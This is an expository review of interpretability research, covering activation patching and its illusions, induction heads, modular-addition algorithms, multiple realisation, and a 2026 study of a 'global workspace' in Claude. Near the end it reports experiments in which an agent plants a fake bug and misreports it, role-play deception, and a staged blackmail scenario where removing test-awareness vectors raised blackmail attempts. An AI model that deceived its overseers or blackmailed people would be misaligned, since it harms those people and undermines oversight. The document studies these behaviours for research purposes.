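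Makelov and colleagues argue that MLPs in language models offer plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. They used distributed alignment search on the indirect-object task to find a direction representing which name comes first. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and repeated each patch with the ineffective part of the direction removed:

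| What they patched | Reduction in the margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All activations of the MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% would bring the average margin to zero. The method succeeds with the direction in the residual stream, which flips most answers and still works after the removal. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP layer, which includes that direction, slightly helps the model, so the MLP direction seems to work only when the rest of the layer keeps values from a different prompt.

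Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these effects reflect how networks spread information over many neurons, and they object to the evidence on three main grounds.

Wu and colleagues object that the test rejects good explanations. They apply it to the third hidden value of the toy network, which both sides accept as the working part. Without its ineffective component, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. They get 1.8 because they leave the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, so the third value passes, but the misleading direction then passes too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the working one only 20%. Either way, the test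 can't identify the working part in the toy network, because the output there depends on a single combination of the hidden values.

Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4.2% of answers means the search found nothing. The margin can change a lot without changing the answer. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts often contribute to one signal, so three parts with this much influence would together change the answer. Both positions are reasonable. The change in margin measures whether an intervention has influence, while the share of flipped answers measures whether that influence is enough to change the answer.

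The third objection concerns a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may fit only that pair, and that it matches an uninteresting algorithm that just returns the other prompt's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 than about terminology. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, also found about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels are artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden values can turn the misleading direction into the working one. They reply that in a language model such a rotation would have to mix activations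 from different components. The MLP result is therefore good reason to distrust a direction that works where patching the entire component does nothing.

The original study of this circuit credited two heads in layer 8 with sending information about the order of the names. In their own search, Wu and colleagues found that the layer's attention output as a whole had an interchange accuracy of about 48%, but each head alone had 0% and the two heads together less than 20%. Leaving out either of the two did the most damage, so they matter more than the others, but the layer's heads seem to carry the information jointly.

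### Mappings that do the computing

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows far more complicated mappings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, almost any algorithm for a task can count as an abstraction of almost any network, under fairly mild assumptions such as different inputs producing different internal states. They also trained non-linear mappings on language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect-object task, and reached 100% interchange accuracy.

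A very small network shows how this can happen. It has two neurons that hold the inputs *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if the second neuron exceeds 0.5. The output is always *y*, and the first neuron has no effect on it. An algorithm could also produce *y* in a roundabout way, by first computing *D* = *x* XOR *y*, which records whether the inputs differ, and then outputting *x* XOR *D*. The network doesn't perform this calculation.

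Suppose the mapping translates the neurons' values (*x*, *y*) into (*x*, *D*). The researcher translates the activations, replaces *D* with the value *D*′ from another input, and translates back, which gives (*x*, *x* XOR *D*′). The network then outputs *x* XOR *D*′, which matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The outputs match for all 16 pairs of inputs, so interchange accuracy is 100%, even though the network contains no XOR and the mapping supplied it during translation.

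If the researcher can patch only along a direction, the false algorithm fails. When the original input is (0, 0) and the other is (1, 0), the algorithm predicts an output of 1, because *D*′ is 1 and *x* is 0. Patching along a unit direction (*v*₁, *v*₂) sets the second neuron to *v*₁*v*₂, which can't exceed 0.5, so the network outputs 0. Across all 16 pairs, the best direction passes 10, or 62.5%.

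Restricting the mapping makes it possible for an algorithm to fail, and a high score is evidence about the network only if failure was possible. More than one algorithm can still fit, as Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR network, even though their mappings only assigned variables to neurons. The restriction also doesn't rule out dormant pathways, since the misleading patch in Makelov and colleagues' toy network used a single direction.

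Limiting the search to directions can also make researchers reject a correct algorithm, because a network may encode a variable in a way that no direction captures. Geiger and colleagues give the example of small recurrent networks with "onion" representations. They think a general theory shouldn't assume that all variables correspond to directions, and they treat each proposed way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test by experiment. But Sutter and colleagues argue that once researchers allow non-linear mappings, they have no principled way to decide how complex the mappings can be.

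The result for random weights suggests running the same search, with the same kind of mapping, on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the untrained copy equally well, its score on the trained network is not evidence about what training produced.

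## One capacity realised differently in different networks

An untrained copy is one kind of second network that researchers can compare with the one they are studying. Claims about what a capacity requires in general depend on such comparisons, because two statements are easy to confuse:

- This network loses the capacity when researchers remove the part.
- Every network that has the capacity has a part of this kind.

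A network that has a capacity but lacks a particular part would refute the general claim that the capacity requires that part. An ablation that makes a network fail cannot provide this counterexample, because the damaged network lacks both the part and the capacity. It is also a poor guide to networks that never had the part, because training adjusted the damaged network's other weights to work alongside the part, and a network without it might have learned another method. Barez and colleagues make the related point that ablating a part of a finished model shows that the part is necessary at that stage of training, but not that its formation caused the ability to develop.

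To test whether a capacity requires a particular part, researchers can retrain the network from different random weights, change its architecture, block the part during training, or remove it and train further. Induction heads are the best-studied case because researchers have tried most of these methods on them.

### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

An induction head is an attention head that copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the current token is "Mrs", the head raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. In the usual circuit, a head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it. The induction head then attends to a position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies the token there.

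Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of the prompt to predict later ones. They measured it as the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 50th token minus its loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step circuit, showed no such jump and formed no induction heads.

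Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head could match on a mixture of a token and its predecessor, which lets a single layer do induction. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is better evidence about networks in general than an ablation, because in-context learning appeared where the new design made induction possible. It also shows that induction does not need a separate head to record the previous token, even though the circuit in a standard model relies on one.

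Ablation supported the proposal in small models. Small models built only from attention layers lost almost all their in-context learning when their induction heads were removed. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models and rated that evidence as correlational. They also noted that models might instead be learning a general ability to combine layers at this point in training, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

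Even induction has more than one implementation. Olsson and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 of a circuit in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which then attends to the token after it. Altering the copied position would make this induction head attend to the wrong token, but the usual circuit has no copied position to alter.

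### A different measure and a different kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activations represent the task shown by a prompt's examples. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's activation with its average on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

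The 2% of heads that ranked highest for induction and the 2% that ranked highest as function-vector heads did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that do both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while sparing the top 2% of heads of the other kind, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten worked examples in each prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

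This contradicts the 2022 proposal less than it seems to, because the two measures capture different capacities. On the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as the models got larger. Text often repeats itself, so copying lowers the loss late in a long passage, but it does not produce the capital of Egypt when the prompt contains only the pairs Greece–Athens and China–Beijing.

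Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun with high induction scores, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads are a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector heads. Ablating the finished model cannot test this, because induction heads may be necessary during training but not afterwards.

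### Training with copying suppressed

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea with a training method called HAPAX, which leaves a token out of the training loss if it completes a pair of tokens that has already appeared in the same text. The model is therefore not trained to copy the second "Dursley" after "Mrs". They trained a one-billion-parameter model this way on 41.7 billion tokens, 31.7% of which were excluded from the loss, and trained an ordinary model on the same text.

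HAPAX reduced copying. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% below the ordinary model's. Excluding the same number of tokens at random barely changed accuracy, which was 93.5% after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% with ordinary training and 13.3% with HAPAX. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached an induction score above 80% at some point, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

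The researchers then gave the models 34 tasks whose answers have to come from the model's own knowledge or skill, with five examples per prompt. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one can still appear among the examples, so the researchers also ran a version that prevented this. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
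| All 34 tasks, right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Four tasks on word forms and meanings | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Eight translation tasks | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Three tasks on whole passages, such as judging sentiment | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| All 34 tasks, models with 2.8 billion parameters | 23.0% | 25.2% |

The second row probably makes HAPAX look better than it is. Keeping the right answer out of the examples hurts any model that tends to repeat an answer it has seen, and the ordinary model's accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7% under this rule. The word and translation tasks are a fairer comparison because the ordinary model scored the same on them with and without the rule. HAPAX did better than the ordinary model on both groups. Function-vector heads also developed in the HAPAX model and were important for these tasks.

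These results are strong evidence against the idea that models need many induction heads to appear suddenly before they can learn abstract tasks from examples. They do not show that a network can do without induction entirely, because one strong head and some copying remained. A defender of the stepping-stone conjecture could argue that a little induction is enough. Şahin and colleagues tried a stricter version that also excluded near-repetitions, which cut copying by 89%, but average accuracy fell to 10.9%. Since this version excluded more than half of the training tokens, the fall could come from lost training as easily as from lost induction. The main comparison also rests on one training run per condition, although two further pairs of runs on different hardware showed the same pattern.

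Two abandoned methods for suppressing induction heads are as informative as the one that worked. One penalised the model during training whenever its heads showed the attention pattern typical of induction. The pattern weakened, but the model still learned to copy by reading from a position one place away from the usual one. The other method reset any head to random weights once its induction score passed 0.3, then continued training. Under this method, a model with 160 million parameters developed three times as many induction heads as usual.

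The resetting experiment shows that no particular head is necessary, because training on ordinary text will build others. The penalty experiment shows that copying does not need the standard attention pattern. Ablating a finished model would have shown neither of these things, only that copying stops. The two results also explain why Şahin and colleagues ended up changing the incentive to copy rather than targeting the heads.

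### Other designs and sizes

Later studies suggest that a network's reliance on induction heads depends on its architecture. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in component for copying from the prompt. In one test, versions with 1.7 billion parameters had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copied repeated random sequences better, with a different component doing most of the copying.

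Reliance on induction heads can also increase. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly. The researchers ablated induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, the same precaution Yin and Steinhardt took. When they ablated a large enough share of induction heads, accuracy on tasks learned from examples fell further in both kinds of model than in a standard one.

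Results also vary among ordinary models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task, while a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but still beat chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the single strongest induction head significantly impaired copying in three small models from the OPT and Pythia families but had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing one head is a small intervention, and other heads in GPT-2 may have compensated for its loss. Still, a researcher who tested only one of these models could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

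### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is addition with wrap-around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks learn it perfectly, so researchers can compare whole solutions. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained many networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that the networks learn different algorithms.

Both algorithms begin by placing each number on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°, which gives 120°, the position of 4. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 60°, and the midpoint between 7 and 9, which also add up to 4, lies in exactly the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices,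 the midpoint falls in. For inputs *a* and *b* and a candidate answer *c*, the scores are

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is a weakness. When the inputs are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and carries no information about the sum. The algorithms also need different operations. The Clock has to multiply, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which MLPs compute easily.

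Zhong and colleagues varied how much a network could use attention, from none to the normal amount. As attention increased, the solutions switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. In a network without attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest used lines and more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

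Two later papers, mostly by the same group, argue that the networks share a solution despite these differences. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. On their account, each group of neurons similarly responds to a different set of candidate answers, and only the right answer is in every set. The sets are approximate because the modulus, 59, has no smaller factors to divide by. The theory predicts that the number of groups should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs.

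McCracken and colleagues accept that networks may carry out this plan through very different circuits, much as two programs can follow the same search procedure but store their data differently. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the Clock and Pizza circuits differ. They model each neuron in the first MLP layer as adding a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*. If the two waves are shifted by the same amount, a group of such neurons depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the midpoint that the Pizza circuit uses. In both the Clock and the Pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in a group, and the geometry matched that of the midpoint. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

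If so, the best-known example of two algorithms for one task came from misunderstanding one of them. Some variety remains, however, because a network that receives the two inputs side by side, without adding them first, needed four dimensions and kept track of each input separately. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat this as a more general version of the same geometry. The non-circular networks are harder to fit into this account, and their unexplained curves might be mixtures of several waves or different solutions altogether.

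Networks certainly differ in the particular circles they use. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) describes three networks trained from different random weights to add modulo 53, which allows 26 equally valid circles. All three learned to rotate around circles, but not the same ones. One network may therefore fail without a circle that another never uses.

The result of an ablation can change as a single network trains. When Schiffman kept training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the networks spread the computation over more and more circles. The number of dimensions that were enough to do the task stayed the same, but the number that had to be removed to make the network fail rose sharply. Spreading the computation over every valid circle keeps the weights small, which lowers the penalty. An ablation that destroys the ability early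 in training could therefore have little effect later, although the network still adds in the same way.

### Multiple realisation

Philosophers of mind have argued about the same kind of inference since the 1960s. The identity theory held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, so that pain, for example, is a certain kind of neural activity. In "Psychological Predicates" (1967), Hilary Putnam replied that this requires every creature that can feel pain or hunger, including mammals and octopuses, to share the relevant brain state. The theory would be false if even one mental state, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in mammals and octopuses. He thought such cases almost certainly exist, and proposed that mental states are functional states, defined by their causes and effects. The claim that different physical states can play the same role is called multiple realisation.

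Jerry Fodor extended the argument to science in general in "Special Sciences" (1974). Economic laws apply to monetary exchanges, but people can pay with banknotes, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Fodor concluded that an economic law can be a genuine law without corresponding to any single physical law. By the same reasoning, a true generalisation about in-context learning need not correspond to any generalisation about attention heads.

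William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in "Multiple Realizability Revisited" (1999) that the argument for multiple realizability compares minds and brains at different levels of detail. Human hunger and octopus hunger count as the same state only when described coarsely, while the brain states involved count as different only when described in detail. Neuroscientists routinely identify corresponding brain areas in different species despite many differences in detail.

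In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro ask which differences between things that do the same job make them different realisations. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realisations in any interesting sense, because the metal doesn't affect how they remove corks. A corkscrew with a lever and one with geared wings are better candidates, because they remove corks in different ways. Polger and Shapiro accept that multiple realisation occurs but think it is much rarer than philosophers have assumed, because many supposed examples differ only in ways that, like the choice of metal, don't affect how the job is done.

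By this standard, dissimilar weights or different circles in two networks are weak evidence of multiple realisation. Copying from a position one place along is probably a superficial difference too, since the head still retrieves the same information from the earlier text. The GPT-2 induction circuit, which passes on a position, is a better example. The Clock and the Pizza use different operations and fail on different inputs, so they would be a good example if both occurred, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that both do.

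The level of description affects both whether a claim of necessity across networks is true and whether it is informative. It is false that copying requires heads with the standard attention pattern, and the broader claim that copying requires something that retrieves earlier tokens adds little to the observation that the network can copy. Useful claims lie in between, and testing them requires a criterion for when two networks count as alike. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) offers one by translating trained networks into short programs in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers compute. With ten training runs per task, the method sometimes recovered the same program from networks whose circuits differed. Researchers can check such a criterion on networks already known to be alike or different. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic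 Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes how to train models of very different sizes to implement one program, and others to implement different programs for the same task.

### Degeneracy in biology

Biologists have a related concept, degeneracy, with a stronger experimental basis. "Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems" (Edelman and Gally, 2001) defines it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, and distinguishes it from redundancy, in which the elements are identical. The genetic code is degenerate because several different three-letter DNA sequences specify the same amino acid. Degeneracy also helps explain why animals often seem healthy after researchers disable a gene that looked important.

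Degenerate elements, unlike identical copies, produce the same result in some conditions and different results in others. The ordinary and HAPAX models fit this description. Their average scores on the 34 abstract tasks were within about a point of each other, but when picking the first of three words in a list, the ordinary model scored 94.9% and the HAPAX model 19.1%. Whether they have the same capacity depends on which tasks one includes in it. If someone offers such a pair as a counterexample, a critic can therefore reply that the second network has a slightly different ability.

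### What all solutions might share

Because networks differ from one another, Schiffman looks for what they have in common. The method finds a "core", a small set of directions in a network's activations that are both active and influential. Schiffman then ablates the core to test whether it is necessary, and separately ablates everything else to test whether the core is sufficient.

Three small transformers learned to predict sequences made up of four symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights were almost unrelated, and their cores lay in nearly perpendicular directions. But each core had three dimensions, and after a change of coordinates their contents matched almost perfectly (correlations near 0.99). The task alone can explain this agreement. There are four possible current symbols and so four predictions to make, and four points span at most three dimensions.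 Any network that predicts well has to distinguish these four cases, so the information is necessary, but no particular part of the network has to hold it.

Schiffman also found cores in six language models, from GPT-2 small to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. For subject–verb agreement, a single direction controlled whether each model preferred singular or plural verbs. This is not very surprising, because the test measures only the strength of that preference, a single number that one direction can carry. The indirect-object result is more substantial. The models used cores at two places, and a linear rule connecting the two carried over from one model family to another. All six models are transformers trained on large amounts of text, so the similarity could come from their shared design and training. A language model with a different architecture would be a harder test.

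## The 2026 claim of a global workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that Claude models hold a small set of representations that many tasks use for silent, multi-step reasoning, while most routine abilities work without them. Much of their evidence comes from an ablation with a large, selective effect, so the usual questions about replacement values, controls and backups apply.

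The name comes from global workspace theory, which also inspired the design of He and Wu's AFGW. According to the theory, the brain's specialised processes work largely in isolation, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace that all these processes can access. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that Claude has something that functions similarly, and they take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

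### The Jacobian lens

A language model computes its logits by multiplying the last layer's vector by a fixed matrix, *W_U*. Applying the same matrix to a vector from a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens, often gives nonsense in the earlier layers, because the later layers would have transformed that vector first. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix that approximates what the later layers do:

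*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, token *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, token *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h* is the residual stream, and each derivative measures how much a small change at layer *l* alters the final vector at the same token or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these derivatives over 1,000 passages of general text, which removes effects specific to one passage and keeps an activation's general tendency to make the model output a certain word, now or later. Each row of *W_U* *J*ₗ is the lens vector for one token. The better an activation lines up with a token's vector, the higher that token ranks in the lens's readout.

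Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an essay published on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports a similar readout from Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, with "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so lens vectors can combine to make any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be made by adding a few lens vectors, usually 25 at most, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the closest such combination to it, and these components never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues found meaningful readouts from about 38% to 92% of the way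 through the network. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones show the word the model is about to produce.

### What the ablation removed

At every token, and in every layer of a chosen band, the researchers found the ten most active lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. If *v* is a lens vector scaled to length 1, removing it replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

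The researchers did not remove any word among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, because doing so would have stopped the model from giving an answer it had worked out correctly. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range.

Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less. Where they did change, the model usually gave a plausible continuation that did not reflect something the model would have had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

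The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as a reference:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the intact model's score, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |
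| Depends on how the model answers | Grade-school maths, which suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly |

Gurnee and colleagues explain the maths result by saying that a model doesn't have to hold its intermediate results in the J-space if it writes them down.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates the experiment by describing it as "deleting the J-space entirely". The researchers estimated that about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, but they removed at most ten, only in some layers, and exempted likely next words. The five unaffected tasks therefore show what the model can do with a reduced J-space, but perhaps not what it can do without one.

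### Swapping one concept for another

Another experiment exchanges two concepts instead of deleting any. Suppose an activation has coordinate *c*₁ along the "spider" vector *v*₁ and *c*₂ along the "ant" vector *v*₂. The swap produces

*h* + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)*v*₁ + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)*v*₂

The swap exchanges the coordinates along the two vectors and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. For example, coordinates of 3 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 3. After the swap, Claude answers that the animal has 6 legs.

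On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept made the corresponding new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5, and in 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. General damage to a model could cause wrong answers, but it wouldn't regularly produce the answer that fits the new concept. The lens vectors also come from ordinary text, whereas the misleading interventions that Makelov and colleagues studied came from a search for directions that change the answer.

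The "spider" vector might already contain some "8" and the "ant" vector some "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model represents the animal before the number of legs.

The swap shows that lens vectors can redirect the answer, but other directions might do so equally well. To find out, the researchers represented each intermediate concept in a way that didn't use the lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into a J-space component, with typically 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

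| What they swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

The small J-space component had about twice the effect of the much larger remainder. The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect arose because later layers read the new concept there and wrote it into the J-space.

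However, when the researchers swap China for France in the remainder and hold the J-space coordinates at their normal values, those coordinates still supply "China" to every later layer. The drop to 6% shows that the J-space usually determines the answer when the two parts conflict, but it does not show that the remainder is unable to produce the answer alone. The ablation partly addresses this because it removes the J-space signal without supplying a conflicting one, and the model then fails at nearly all two-step questions. But it also removes other active words, so the cleanest test would set only the concept's coordinates to a value that favours neither country.

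### Whether the tasks share one representation

The swap also tests whether different tasks use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. Anthropic argues that one edit could not have changed all these answers if each type of question relied on its own representation of the country.

This doesn't quite follow, because the researchers made the swap at every token and across a band of layers. If Claude kept several copies in the same format at different tokens or layers, the swap would have changed all of them at once. The result is good evidence for a shared format, but many copies could share a format without there being a single store that every process reads.

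The result also varied by subject. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues say that Claude might handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens vectors for number words might not match the directions Claude uses. The swaps alone can't show which explanation is right.

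### Reversing the effect of training

If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something in one situation might change how it thinks in others. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only to produce reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They never asked it to reflect during the tests.

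One test used 27 transcripts in which an AI agent failed to find a software bug, planted one, and then had to report its progress. Another AI model scored the reports from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. The researchers then removed the lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, all of which training had made more active. The trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25.

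The untrained model is a useful control because it shows that removing these vectors doesn't make every model dishonest. A second control would remove equally strengthened words unrelated to ethics, to test whether the topic of the words matters.

The effect was less clear on 100 role-play scenarios in which the model had secret instructions to deceive the user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablation raised it to 0.23. But ablation also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so 0.10 of the trained model's 0.18 increase might be an effect that ablation has on any version of the model.

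A similar ablation changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in a staged scenario that gives an AI assistant a motive and the means to blackmail an executive. The intact model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", which had become active as the model read the prompt. The model then wrote that the situation was a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in the large majority of runs, so recognising the test was at most part of why it behaved well.

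### Task format and difficulty

The unaffected and damaged tasks differ in more than how much silent reasoning they need. In the five unaffected tasks, the model chooses between options, gives a short verdict or finds words in a passage. In the damaged ones, it has to recall or compose an answer. Gurnee and colleagues list factual recall among the abilities that survive, based on the multiple-choice questions. But answering trivia is also largely factual recall, and it suffered badly, which is a problem for the intended reading. An obvious difference between the two tasks is that a multiple-choice question includes the right answer.

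The rule that spares likely next words could add to this, because it protects a one-word verdict such as "positive" when the model is about to give it, but not the points a summary will make three sentences later.

Difficulty is another possible explanation. The intact model answered nearly all the two-step questions correctly, but its margins could still have been narrow. Comparing the two versions of the maths test doesn't settle this, because answering without written steps is both harder and more dependent on silent reasoning.

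Two other experiments are more convincing on this point. In one, Claude read passages in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. Claude then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. Format can't explain this, because writing a continuation is as open-ended as any of the damaged tasks. Claude could have read the language from the unchanged Spanish text in every task, but it did so only in some.

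The other experiment used 63 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in the early part of the workspace range left Claude able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing it in the late part made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

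This is a double dissociation that crosses over, so a difference in difficulty can't explain it. Removing a different country's vector with equal force in the early layers had a much smaller effect. The late result is nearly true by construction, since lens vectors are directions that make the model say a word. The early result is more interesting because it suggests that Claude uses the vector there to hold back a word.

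### Content that the lens cannot name

The lens has one vector per token, so it has none for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Anthropic published three invited responses to the study in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), including one by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They imagine a true workspace, the "W-space", that the J-space only approximates. The W-space might contain a single representation for "dog", where the lens has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", and another for "sheepdog", which may have no token of its own.

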